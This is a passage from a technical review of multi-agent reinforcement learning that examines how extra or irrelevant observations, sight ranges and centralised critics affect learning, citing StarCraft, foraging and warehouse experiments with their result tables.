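Unlike a lookup table, a linear model generalises from each situation to all others. If we fit a linear model with d inputs to n samples by least squares, its expected excess error is about σ²d/n when n is much larger than d, where σ² is the noise variance. An agent with 10 inputs and 1,000 samples therefore has an excess error of about 1% of the noise variance. If it also receives 10 inputs from each of nine teammates, this rises to about 10%. The exact figure for independent Gaussian inputs is σ²d/(n − d − 1), which grows rapidly as d approaches n. With 900 inputs and the same 1,000 samples, the excess error is about nine times the noise variance.

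For a linear model, the excess error grows in proportion to the number of inputs instead of doubling with each one. With 10,000 samples, going from three inputs to ten raises it from 0.03% to 0.1% of the noise variance, which hardly matters. But a linear model only works if the true relationship is linear. It would get a rule such as "brake if exactly one of these two cells is occupied" wrong with any amount of data. Neural networks fall somewhere between a table and a linear model, so we can't predict from theory alone how much a given useless input will harm learning.

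Regularisation reduces the damage from irrelevant inputs. A penalty on large weights makes the model respond less to every input, including the useless ones, but adds some bias. A penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero works better when few inputs matter because, if the inputs aren't too strongly correlated, the excess error grows with the number of relevant inputs and only with the logarithm of the total number of inputs.

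### Poor policies collect poor data

Both examples assume a fixed set of samples, but a reinforcement learner collects its samples with its current policy, so an early mistake also affects what it can learn next. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a vicious circle in which learning starts from a random network, extra information makes the network harder to train, and the worse policy then gathers worse data.

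Suppose a warehouse robot must make ten correct choices in a row to receive a reward. If it gets each choice right 96% of the time, about two thirds of its attempts succeed. If useless inputs lower its accuracy to 56%, only 0.3% succeed. The robot would then need more samples to learn, and only about 1/200 as many of its samples would contain a reward.

This argument assumes that the agent learns from its own behaviour and that it reaches the informative experience only after a long run of good choices. Demonstrations by a competent policy, rewards for partial progress or episodes that start near the goal would all weaken the effect. Hu and colleagues argue for the circle by reasoning, and their experiments don't separate it from the ordinary need for more samples.

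### Accidental correlations

With little data, some useless input will correlate with the reward by chance. The strongest such correlation will typically be about 0.2 among 10 useless inputs measured on 100 samples, and almost 0.3 among 100 inputs. The agent can't distinguish a chance correlation from a weak real cause, so it learns to act on the useless input.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies the problem with a single agent, which sees one underlying task through many observation functions. These functions combine useful features with decorative ones that vary from function to function, as *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. An agent trained on some of the functions may fail on others, even though the task hasn't changed. For a one-step control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the 2019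 paper proves that gradient descent from random Gaussian weights must leave a gap between training and test performance.

Such a gap can arise in a linear model because gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover. The weights keep their random starting values in every other direction, and these values disturb the agent's actions when a new input has a component in one of those directions. Smaller starting weights, weight decay or more varied training observations would reduce the damage.

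An agent can also create the correlation itself, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. While an agent follows a fixed policy, a timer or its own last few actions can reveal where it is. It may learn to rely on them and then fail when it takes a different path through the same environment. Teammates' policies can have the same effect. Suppose a teammate always heads left when the left shelf is requested. A robot that sees the shelf directly may still learn to follow the teammate, and this habit fails when the teammate's policy changes, which keeps happening while the team is learning.

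It is less clear how much this matters on ordinary benchmarks. When agents train on millions of samples and are tested in the same environment, most chance correlations average out, leaving only the correlations that the policies themselves produce.

### Inputs and actions that grow with the team

In the lookup table, each additional teammate adds seven bits of observations, which multiplies the number of situations by 128. A network given the joined observations of four RWARE robots receives 284 numbers instead of 71. It must learn separately what each robot's block of numbers means, unless the designer builds in the fact that teammates are interchangeable or uses an architecture that filters their data.

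Joint actions grow even faster. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained two predators and two prey with lookup tables on 5×5 and 8×8 grids, for 200,000 episodes each. Every table used the positions of all four agents, so the comparison held observations fixed. Independent learners each stored values for their own five actions. A central learner stored values for its team's 25 joint actions, and each agent then acted by averaging over what its partner might do. The predators covered much less of the larger table:

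| What the predators tried | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single actions tried, independent learners | 67–83% | 34–43% |
| Share of joint actions tried, central learner | 18–27% | 7–9% |
| Visits where the top-rated action was untried, independent learners | 2–7% | 51–82% |
| Visits where the top-rated action was untried, central learner | 7–27% | 87–94% |

Predators trained centrally took up to 18.2 steps longer to capture their prey, and prey trained centrally survived up to 24.4 fewer steps. When both predators instead carried out the best joint action in the table, they caught fast prey in 23.7 steps rather than 40.8 on the small grid. On the large grid, where they had almost never tried that joint action, the same change made them 6–15% slower.

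Training five times longer on the small grid roughly doubled the gap between the methods when each played against itself, although this test had only three seeds. Part of the gap came from the summed team reward rather than the size of the table, and the gap almost vanished when Atif and Atif removed the extra rewards for getting closer to the prey. On the large grid, even the rule for breaking ties between equally rated actions changed which method won. The experiment is good evidence that joint tables outgrow the data but weaker evidence about how much this reduces return.

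### The parts of Hu and colleagues' error bound

Hu and colleagues also analyse mathematically where the errors come from. They assume that the team's optimal value is roughly a weighted sum of the agents' optimal values, Q_tot ≈ Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ. Each agent learns its Qᵢ by fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a network to the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. Err measures how much worse the learned sum estimates the team's value than the best possible weighted sum does. With n agents, N samples, T rounds of fitting and rewards no larger than M,

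Err ≤ √n · ‖w\* − ŵ‖ · ‖√Varₙ(Q\*)‖ + 4γ^(T+1)M/(1 − γ)² + (4φγ/(1 − γ)²) · √ω + O(√(ln N₀ / N)).

| Part of the bound | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| √n · ‖w\* − ŵ‖ · ‖√Varₙ(Q\*)‖ | Credit assignment: the error in the learned weights ŵ, multiplied by how much the values differ between agents | Better weights, or agents with similar values |
| 4γ^(T+1)M/(1 − γ)² | Algorithmic error from stopping after T rounds | More rounds |
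| (4φγ/(1 − γ)²) · √ω | Approximation error: ω is how badly the best network can miss an update target, and φ grows when the data cover the wrong situations | A more flexible network, or better coverage |
| O(√(ln N₀ / N)) | Statistical error: N₀ is roughly the number of distinguishably different functions the network can represent | More samples, or a more restricted network |

If all agents share one network, the statistical error shrinks because they pool nN samples. The bound also gains a bias term, which measures how far the agents' own best value functions are from the shared one. The variance in the credit term now depends on how different the agents' inputs are, so the error is smaller when agents observe similar things. In the analysis, communication can help because sharing observations makes the agents' inputs more alike.

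Communication also increases the statistical error. Under assumptions about how smooth the update targets are, this error shrinks with the number of samples N at a rate of about N^(−β/(2β + t)), where β measures smoothness and t is the number of inputs the target depends on, called active inputs. If β = 2, halving the error takes about 11 times as many samples with three active inputs and 128 times as many with ten. Hu and colleagues conclude that communication slows convergence because it raises t.

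An irrelevant observation can still count as active because the assumption covers the update target for every function the network can represent, including functions that respond to the useless input. If the weather on the far side of the map persists from one step to the next, the update target for such a function depends on it, even though the optimal action values don't. An input that is random noise, drawn afresh at each step, would not raise t in this way.

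The analysis assumes that each agent learns independently and has its own reward, which Hu and colleagues call idealistic. The bound is an upper limit, so a larger bound doesn't prove a larger error. It is also very loose, because at γ = 0.99 the factor in front of the approximation error is almost 40,000 times φ. The bound indicates which changes are likely to raise or lower the error, but not by how much.

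Their StarCraft experiments loosely fit the predicted trade-off. Communication raised the final episode reward from 17.1 to 18.3 in a scenario where the agents' views overlapped by 32%, but lowered it from 16.4 to 15.5 in one where they overlapped by 21%. The results with different sight ranges followed a similar pattern.

### Useless input to the actor and to the critic

An irrelevant observation can enter through the actor or the critic. The actor uses its inputs whenever it acts, so a policy that has learned to respond to a distant teammate keeps doing so after training. The critic, or the mixer in QMIX, is not used during execution, so its errors can do lasting damage only through the updates that shaped the policy.

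The critic's inputs also can't change the best attainable return, which depends only on what the actor observes.

### Centralised critics have the same average gradient and more noise

Researchers have often assumed that a critic with more information must be better. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this isn't generally true. Let Q(h, a) be the team's expected return given everyone's histories and actions, and let Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) be the same return given only agent i's history and action. The two are related by

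Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ].

Agent i's policy depends only on hᵢ, so its expected gradient averages over everything else and is the same with either critic.

A centralised critic therefore can't fix coordination problems by itself. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first, they earn 11, but if one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 30. When both choose at random, agent 1's first action is worth −19/3 on average and its third 11/3, so both agents move towards their third actions, which together earn only 5. The centralised critic learns the payoff of 11, but the agents' updates average it with the −30. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with either kind of critic ended up earning 5, while a single controller earned 11.

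The variance of the gradient is at least as high with the centralised critic as with the local one. In Lyu and colleagues' Morning Game, one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the partner chooses at random, the local critic's estimate for cereal is always 1.5, while the centralised critic's is 3 or 0 depending on the partner's choice, a variance of 2.25. Teammates' observations add noise in the same way. In another game, two agents each have to guess what the other has observed, and earn 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. The local critic's estimate is always 0, while the centralised critic's estimates have a variance of 50, and the extra detail does not help an agent guess better.

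The extra variance comes only from information that affects the team's return, because a perfectly accurate critic would ignore any other input. But a shared reward includes what distant teammates earn, such as a delivery that a far-away robot is about to make. Information about those teammates can therefore add variance even when it has no bearing on the agent's own choice.

The theorem uses exact action values, so its result may not hold for practical algorithms. PPO-style methods usually weight an action by the sampled reward minus the critic's estimate. If the distant delivery earns 1 or 0 depending on something only the distant robot sees, a local critic can't predict that reward, and its full variance enters the other agents' updates. A centralised critic predicts the reward and subtracts it, which lowers the variance in this case.

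A critic can also have too little information. Many methods give the critic the true state but not what the agents have observed so far. Lyu and colleagues use the tiger problem to show that the resulting gradient can be biased. Two agents listen twice and then each open the door that seems safer, which ends the episode. The state-only critic values listening at −18.2 whatever the agents have heard, although the true value at the start is −16.2. Once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the other door is worth almost 20, but the critic can't distinguish this situation from the start. A critic that takes both the histories and the state is unbiased, though its gradient has the highest variance of all.

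These theorems assume that each critic has learned its values exactly. In practice, a critic with only a local history has the hardest learning problem, because it must average over unseen teammates whose policies keep changing. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice of critic as a trade-off between bias in the learned critic and variance in the policy updates. On most of their benchmarks, the local and joint-history critics performed about the same. The joint-history critic was less stable in several navigation tasks, and it fell behind in Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, when the grid grew from 6×6 to 12×12. The critic with both histories and state did best overall despite its variance. In most StarCraft scenarios the state-only critic did best, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to hidden, far-away units having little effect on an agent's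 decisions.

### What happens when experimenters change the critic's inputs

The most direct comparison comes from Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, who popularised MAPPO. They tested a local critic (IPPO), a critic with the global state plus the agent's own observation, and a version of the latter with repeated features removed. On most of the 23 StarCraft maps, all three won nearly every game. The differences appear on the hardest maps, shown here as median win rates over six seeds, in percent:

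| Map | IPPO | Global and local input | Repeats removed | Global and local input, shorter training | Repeats removed, shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 69.5 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 89.1 | 93.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 63.3 | 84.4 | 18.8 | 75.0 |
| MMM2 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 28.1 | 51.6 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84.4 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 81.2 | 78.1 |

Removing the repeats helped most on two maps under shorter training, as we would expect if superfluous inputs mainly increase the number of samples needed for learning. But the standard deviations on those maps were between 20 and 40 points, and on 10m_vs_11m, agents with the larger input won 89.1% of games after shorter training, compared with 81.2% for agents with the smaller input. The evidence that redundant features harm learning is therefore suggestive at best.

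Global information clearly helped on 27m_vs_30m, which has the largest team of the 23 maps. It also helped in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. IPPO and MAPPO both averaged about 24 points out of 25 with two players, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.0 and IPPO 20.8. A larger team gives the critic more inputs, but in these tasks the inputs also explain more of the return. Yu and colleagues advise giving the critic both local and global features.

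*TABX* (2026), a battle simulator with adjustable scenarios, tested relevance more deliberately. In scenarios where local observations are enough to estimate the value, such as crossfire and vsrangers, a centralised critic was little or no more accurate, and IPPO won more often than MAPPO. In clover and ribbon, where enemies start out hidden, the centralised critic was much more accurate. Across the experiments, value error and return correlated at −0.82. This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't establish that the useless inputs caused MAPPO's losses, since IPPO also won in a third scenario, ambush.

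The evidence for mixers is thinner. *The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation* (Singh and Rosman, 2023) uses a StarCraft map where each side has 4 exploding banelings and 20 zerglings, and the zerglings mostly need to get out of the way. VDN did better with fewer zerglings. QMIX without the global state beat ordinary QMIX on the versions with 15 zerglings and with none. Singh and Rosman suggest that redundant agents make the state uninformative, but this can't explain the result on the map without zerglings, which has no redundant agents. Yu and colleagues' tuned QMIX also won 100% of games on the original map, so the difficulty may depend heavily on tuning and training time. Singh and Rosman's own method, which learns the team value separately and then divides it among the agents, worked well with every number of zerglings.

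*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh, 2026) tries to combine the benefits of centralised and decentralised critics. It trains one critic and evaluates it twice at each step, once on the global state and once with everything the agent can't observe masked out. If the two advantages have the same sign, the actor learns from the local one. If the signs differ, a gate mixes in the global one, with a weight that grows with the size of the disagreement. Both evaluations are trained on the same centralised target, so the local one still benefits from global information.

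TANDEM had the highest return in eight of nine set-ups. In a task where agents with short-range sensors search for targets, it scored 3.70 against MAPPO's 2.63 with a small team and 6.91 against 5.48 with a larger one. The version that always used the local advantage scored even higher, at 3.81 and 7.14, so the gate did not cause the improvement. Disabling the gate caused a significant loss in only one set-up, a wildfire task in which firefighters and fires come and go. TANDEM also beat MAPPO, by 41.2 to 39.2, in a control task where both evaluations had the same information and the gate did nothing. Some of its lead must therefore come from other differences, perhaps its attention-based critic. Each method was trained with only one seed, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference would remain after retraining.

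## Experiments that vary how far each agent can see

The simplest way to test extra observations is to change only the sight range, keeping the task, algorithm and training time the same. Anything beyond an agent's sight range enters its network as zeros or default values. The longer view contains everything in the shorter one, so it cannot lower the best attainable return. If agents with the longer view get lower returns, training is the cause.

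Too short a view hides things an agent needs, and too long a view can make learning slower or less reliable. Shao and colleagues named this problem the "sight range dilemma" in 2023, when they introduced CAMA. The method is for StarCraft battles in which the number and type of units change from one battle to the next. It ranks the units in an agent's view and keeps the important ones.

### Longer sight ranges in StarCraft

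The widest set of results comes from *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The experimenters trained QMIX on six StarCraft maps with sight ranges of 9 (the default), 15 and 21, using five random seeds for each. These are the average shares of test battles won, with standard deviations over the seeds:

| Map | The two sides | Range 9 | Range 15 | Range 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
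| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines against 6 | 0.102 ± 0.028 | 0.080 ± 0.100 | 0.054 ± 0.079 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 marines against 9 | 0.452 ± 0.114 | 0.234 ± 0.287 | 0.120 ± 0.190 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 marines against 11 | 0.402 ± 0.220 | 0.122 ± 0.202 | 0.186 ± 0.262 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 0.716 ± 0.143 | 0.498 ± 0.409 | 0.292 ± 0.260 |
| 3s5z | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 0.854 ± 0.086 | 0.808 ± 0.094 | 0.784 ± 0.156 |
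| MMM2 | 10 mixed units against 12 | 0.690 ± 0.122 | 0.572 ± 0.113 | 0.190 ± 0.266 |

The average win rate over the six maps falls from 54% at a sight range of 9 to 39% at 15 and 27% at 21. The units' weapons reach only 6, so any extra enemies an agent sees at the longer ranges are too far away to shoot at that moment.

Five seeds is a small sample, and the strength of the evidence varies by map. On 3s_vs_5z, 8m_vs_9m and MMM2, the gap between ranges 9 and 21 is more than three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On 3s_vs_5z, the gap between ranges 9 and 15 is only about one standard error. The range hardly matters on 3s5z, and on 5m_vs_6m QMIX wins so few battles at any range that its win rate has little room to fall.

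The standard deviations also grow with sight range on most maps. On 3s_vs_5z at range 15, the five teams' win rates average 0.498 with a standard deviation of 0.409, close to the largest possible for numbers between 0 and 1. Some of the teams must have learned to win most of their battles and others hardly any. Seeing farther seems to make a training run more likely to fail, but a team that avoids failure may still do well.

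### Shorter views learn faster on grids

In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), the same experimenters used a 10×10 grid with four agents. A randomly placed agent sees about 19% of the cells with a sight range of 2, 49% with a range of 4, 77% with 6 and the whole grid with 10.

The learning curves show that the best sight range can depend on how long the agents train. In one foraging task, agents with a range of 2 were ahead after two million steps, followed by those with a range of 4 and then those with a range of 6. Later the agents with a range of 2 stopped improving and the other two groups overtook them. In this task, then, a longer view mainly delayed learning, as we would expect if extra inputs raise the number of samples an agent needs.

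Agents with longer views do not always catch up within the training budget. In a harder foraging task with four food items, where agents have to cooperate more closely, agents with shorter views did better. Giving the networks a memory helped at every range but did not remove this advantage.

Seeing further did the clearest harm in the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE). In a 10×11 warehouse with two robots, QMIX averaged 5.8 deliveries per episode at a sight range of 3 and 1.5 at a range of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.4 in both cases. QMIX also did well at range 1, the benchmark's default. Each robot's observation contains 71 numbers at range 1, 351 at range 3 and 855 at range 5.

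The additional cells are relevant, because a well-trained robot that sees more shelves should find the next requested one sooner. The warehouse results therefore show that extra observations can hurt training even when a better policy could use them. The team earns nothing until it completes a delivery, so the robots have little reward to help them learn which of their 855 inputs matter.

A view can also be too short. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a small test on Traffic Junction in which cars trained with QMIX learned better policies with a sight range of 1 than with a range of 0, where they saw only their own cell, or with a view of the whole map. The geometry of the task explains this fairly well. A car moves at most one cell per step, and two cars about to enter the same crossing cell from different roads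 usually stand diagonally next to each other. A car needs a range of at least 1 to see that danger, and a longer range mostly gives it earlier notice.

### Choosing the range during training

If short views help early and longer ones help later, a team might do best by changing its range as it learns. The method in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does this by treating each range as one option in a betting game. It works as follows:

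1. The designer lists the allowed ranges, for example 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15.
2. Before each episode, the method gives every range d a score, X(d) + c√(ln min(e, w) / N(d)). Here X(d) is the average return of recent episodes at that range, N(d) is the number of those episodes, e is the number of episodes so far, and w is the length of the window that counts as recent.
3. All agents use the range with the highest score for the whole episode, and the environment blanks out everything beyond it.
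4. QMIX, or any other algorithm, learns from the episode, and the method records the return under the range that the team used.
5. After training, the agents keep the range with the highest average return in the window.

The first part of the score favours ranges that have worked, and the second favours ranges the team has rarely tried. This is the upper-confidence-bound rule from research on multi-armed bandits. The sliding window excludes old returns, which soon become misleading because the best range changes as the agents improve. The experiments used c = 2 and w = 5,000, with StarCraft returns divided by 20 to bring them roughly between 0 and 1.

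The rule quickly drops a bad range but keeps giving training time to a slightly worse one. If one of two ranges earns 0.3 more on average, their scores balance when the team uses the worse range in about 230 of the last 5,000 episodes, or 5%. If the difference is only 0.05, the worse range still gets about 1,500 episodes, or 31%.

Setting out-of-range inputs to zero works because a zero input adds nothing to the next layer of the network, whatever its weight. If a robot built for a sight range of 5 uses a range of 1, 784 of its 855 inputs are zero, and the network behaves almost like one with 71 inputs.

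These are the average returns of teams that always used the longest range on the list and of teams that could choose any range on it. LBF returns run from 0 to 1, and a warehouse return is the number of deliveries.

| Task | Longest range | Always the longest | Chosen during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBF, 2 foods | 6 | 0.998 ± 0.004 | 0.987 ± 0.010 |
| LBF, 2 foods | 10 | 0.988 ± 0.005 | 0.993 ± 0.004 |
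| LBF, 2 foods, cooperative | 6 | 0.972 ± 0.037 | 0.957 ± 0.040 |
| LBF, 2 foods, cooperative | 10 | 0.769 ± 0.384 | 0.925 ± 0.064 |
| LBF, 4 foods, cooperative | 6 | 0.277 ± 0.194 | 0.772 ± 0.068 |
| LBF, 4 foods, cooperative | 10 | 0.338 ± 0.339 | 0.798 ± 0.050 |
| RWARE, 10×11 | 3 | 5.846 ± 1.426 | 11.900 ± 6.474 |
| RWARE, 10×11 | 5 | 1.486 ± 1.361 | 4.762 ± 4.702 |
| RWARE, 10×20 | 3 | 0.182 ± 0.359 | 0.036 ± 0.072 |
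| RWARE, 10×20 | 5 | 0.074 ± 0.148 | 0.050 ± 0.100 |

The method more than doubled the return on the hardest foraging task and made results much more consistent across the five runs. On the easy tasks, both kinds of team ended near the maximum, but the teams that could choose got there sooner. In the small warehouse, deliveries also at least doubled, although the runs differed widely.

In the 10×20 warehouse, the method failed, as did every other method. In three of the four results, the standard deviation is exactly twice the mean, which is what five runs would produce if four delivered nothing and one delivered a little. When almost every return is zero, a rule that compares ranges by their returns has no basis for favouring any range, so it keeps dividing training evenly among them.

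In StarCraft, the gain from letting teams choose their sight range depends heavily on the fixed range used for comparison. Averaged over the six maps, teams that could choose among ranges up to 21 won 57% of their battles, compared with 27% for teams fixed at 21. But teams fixed at the default range of 9 already won 54%, and teams that could choose up to 9 also won 57%. The method mainly undoes the damage of a poorly chosen fixed range. That is useful to a designer who doesn't know the right range in advance, but the gain over the default is only three percentage points. The largest gain over every fixed range was on 10m_vs_11m, where teams that could choose up to 21 won 68% and teams fixed at 9 won 40%.

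The sight ranges the method chose support the learning curves. In LBF, it usually began with short ranges and moved to longer ones. In one StarCraft task, it moved from a range of 6 to a range of 12 and beat every fixed range. In the warehouse, it tried longer ranges first, then quickly settled on a range of 1.

The experimenters also tried a fixed schedule in LBF that increased the range from 2 to 10 in five equal phases. Agents on the schedule beat those that always had the full view, but their return dropped at each switch, and the adaptive rule did better than the schedule. Results also depended on which ranges were available. Agents learned more slowly with all ten ranges from 1 to 10 than with five. Among lists of three ranges, 2, 6 and 10 did better than lists that began with 1 or 3. In the warehouse, teams with five ranges made fewer than half as many deliveries as teams with three,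 although both lists included the range of 1 that works well there.

### The agent's network and the mixer

A longer view could harm either the agents' own networks or QMIX's mixer, and the StarCraft win rates above do not separate the two effects. SMAC normally gives the mixer the true state of the battle, but *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with the observations of all agents joined end to end. The paper does this because many environments offer no complete state, and to study how sight range affects learning from both the individual and the joined observations.

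When the mixer takes the agents' joined observations as input, a longer sight range also gives it more data. The joined vector stays the same length because every agent's observation has a slot for every unit, but many slots hold default values at a short range and fill with repeated information at a long one. On MMM2, ten agents face twelve enemies, so the mixer can receive each enemy's position ten times, each time relative to a different agent.

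Two further tests suggest that this causes much of the loss. When the experimenters gave the mixer the true state, the win rate fell less noticeably as the range grew. In the second test, they gave eight agents an unlimited view and varied how many of the agents' observations were joined to make the state. A single observation already covered every unit, so each extra one repeated what the mixer had. The win rate fell significantly with every added observation, and because the agents themselves saw the same things throughout, all of the harm in this test came through the mixer.

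The scale of the inputs is a smaller problem. SMAC normally divides a unit's distance by the sight range, which gives a number between 0 and 1. To keep the numbers comparable across sight ranges, the experimenters always divided by 9, so a unit at distance 21 appears as 2.3. Networks often learn less smoothly when some inputs are much larger than others, which may account for part of the loss at long range.

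The mixer cannot be the only cause, because the dilemma also appeared with algorithms that don't have one. In tests of IQL, VDN, IPPO and MAPPO on LBF and the warehouse, long views harmed all four algorithms and choosing the range helped. In the four-food cooperative task, choosing the range clearly beat the fixed range with every algorithm. Of the four, only MAPPO trains a network on joint information, so a longer view must also be able to harm networks that read a single agent's observations.

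The experimenters did not repeat these runs on StarCraft, where the mixer seems to hurt performance most. We still need to know whether a longer view hurts a StarCraft team when no mixer takes it as input.

### Views that overlap

An older study fills that gap. Hu and colleagues trained VDN on six StarCraft maps with eight seeds and sight ranges of 6, 9 and 18, and gave each agent its own network. Here are the rewards per episode at the end of training, where 20 is roughly the maximum:

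| Map | Average overlap of views | Range 6 | Range 9 | Range 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4m_vs_5m | 0.47 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_3z | 0.41 | 19.5 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z | 0.40 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z | 0.25 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0.21 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z | 0.18 | 17.7 | 15.3 | 10.4 |

On 3s_vs_5z, the reward fell by almost a third between sight ranges 6 and 18, although there was no mixer to cause the drop. QMIX lost most of its wins at long range on the same map, so at least part of that loss probably came from the agents' own networks.

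The second half of training narrowed the gap only slightly. Halfway through, the agents on 3s_vs_5z earned 15.1 at range 6 and 9.0 at range 18. By the end, the difference had fallen from 6.1 to 5.4, and the range-18 agents still earned less than the range-6 agents had at the halfway point. A much longer run might have let them catch up, as the foraging agents did.

Increasing the sight range from 6 to 18 made almost no difference to reward on the three maps where the agents' views overlapped by 40% or more. On maps with less overlap, it lowered reward by 2.9, 5.4 and 7.3 points, with the loss growing as overlap fell. Hu and colleagues calculate overlap as the area two agents can both see divided by the area of one agent's circle of view, averaged over pairs of agents.

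If two agents with a range of 9 stayed a constant distance apart, an overlap of 0.47 would put them about 8 apart, close enough to see each other at the default range, while an overlap of 0.18 would put them about 13 apart, which is too far. A longer range therefore changes far more of what an agent sees on the low-overlap maps. Hu and colleagues instead argue that agents whose views already overlap a lot learn better when their inputs become more alike, and that agents whose views overlap little learn better when their inputs become more different. The table fits both explanations, but the one based on distance is simpler.

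Hu and colleagues use the term "trajectory-based role diversity" in two opposite senses. Their formula sets it equal to the overlap between agents' views, so agents with identical views would count as the most diverse. In their introduction, they follow the formula and write that communication is unnecessary when the diversity is below 30%. In their closing guideline, they use the opposite sense and advise against communication when the diversity is large. In terms of overlap, the two pieces of advice agree that extra information tends to hurt when the overlap is low, below about 30%.

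Six maps are too few to establish a threshold, and the maps that differ in overlap also differ in other ways. In three of them, the same squad of four different units fights three, four or five zealots. As the number of zealots rises, the overlap falls and the battle gets harder, so either could explain why a longer sight range does more harm. Against three zealots, the squad earns almost the maximum at every range, which would hide any harm. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the marines on 4m_vs_5m earn only about 11 points and a longer range does them no harm.

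### Ranges that made no difference

Zhao and colleagues found no dilemma in two other tasks. In Simple Spread, they let each agent see its own velocity and the relative positions of its 2, 4, 6 or 8 nearest teammates. In a pursuit task, they gave agents sight ranges of 7, 10 and 14. They trained MAPPO with five seeds, and the learning curves were close together in both tasks. They concluded that limited local observations can be enough for near-optimal decisions.

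The same curves show that agents with more information did no worse, but the Simple Spread settings differ little. Each additional teammate adds two numbers, so an agent with eight neighbours receives only 12 more inputs than one with two. In the warehouse, increasing the range from 3 to 5 added 504 inputs. Simple Spread also has no setting without neighbours, so the experiment cannot show the minimum information agents need.

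Two methods can also have close curves and still differ in performance. With five seeds, a 95% confidence interval normally extends about 1.2 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so two intervals can overlap even when the means differ by one standard deviation. The results rule out a collapse like the one on MMM2, but not a modest drop in performance.

Other recent work uses short ranges without comparing them. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave foraging agents a fixed 5×5 view, which is a range of 2. It replaced QMIX's agent networks with ones that also receive a summary drawn from all the agents' histories, and the new team earned more reward than ordinary QMIX on both foraging tasks. This suggests that a 5×5 view leaves out useful information, which agrees with the finding that agents with a range of 2 stop improving early. But the method also added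 a reward for exploring, and performance on one StarCraft map dropped sharply without it, so the extra information may have contributed less than the result suggests.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams*, report that a limited "observation range" helps agents find their way through rooms on a grid. The range determines which teammates an agent may exchange network weights with. It doesn't change what the agent sees when it acts, because the agent's input is always its position and its goal. Agents that exchanged weights with everyone did worse overall than agents that learned alone, because some of their teammates were heading for a different goal. The useful comparison is between relevant and irrelevant teammates, since sharing only with agents that had the same goal gave the shortest routes. Adding a range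 limit to that rule made the routes longer but the learning steadier.

In very large teams, an agent may need to know only roughly what the agents around it are doing. Yang, Liu and Zhou (2023), in *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention*, trained armies of 25 agents on a 28×28 map, where each agent has a range of 6 and takes account of at most its 20 nearest neighbours. They argue that the average action of the N neighbours in view stays close to the average over all agents, using a sampling bound of the form √(ln(2/δ) / 2N). Read as a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, it limits the error to 0.61 with 5 neighbours and 0.30 with 20, at δ = 0.05. Halving this limit takes four times as many neighbours, so each additional neighbour lowers it by less than the last. However, the bound treats the neighbours as a random sample, whereas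 agents that stand close together usually face the same enemies and act alike. It also doesn't account for how hard the longer input is to learn from.

### What a longer range adds to the view

The number of extra inputs doesn't by itself predict how many wins a team loses. Longer ranges cut wins by more than half on 3s_vs_5z, where each stalker has seven other units to track, but barely reduce them on 3s5z, where each agent has fifteen. A longer range changes an agent's input only when there is something in the added ring. In 3s5z, two equal armies meet and fight close together, so most units are probably within a range of 9 already. In 3s_vs_5z, only the stalkers can shoot from a distance, so they do well to alternate between retreating and shooting, which spreads the fight over the map. The low overlap that Hu and colleagues measured there fits this explanation. An experimenter could check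 it on any map by counting how often a longer range reveals a unit that a shorter one misses.

The benefit of a longer range also depends on what the ring contains. A foraging agent that needs a partner may have to look several cells away to find one, which is why a range of 2 eventually falls behind. A car at a junction gains little from seeing beyond the next cell. On 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z, agents earned 18.8 at range 6, 19.7 at range 9 and 15.9 at range 18, so an experiment that compared only two of these ranges could favour either the longer or the shorter view, depending on which two it compared.

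The frequency of rewards probably matters too. Simple Spread rewards agents at every step for being near the landmarks, so they get constant evidence about which inputs to ignore. Warehouse robots get this evidence only after a complete delivery, and they had the largest relative loss from a longer view. But the experiments also differ in algorithm and in the number of added inputs, so they cannot show how much of the difference is due to reward frequency.

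## Experiments that give agents the same information in different forms

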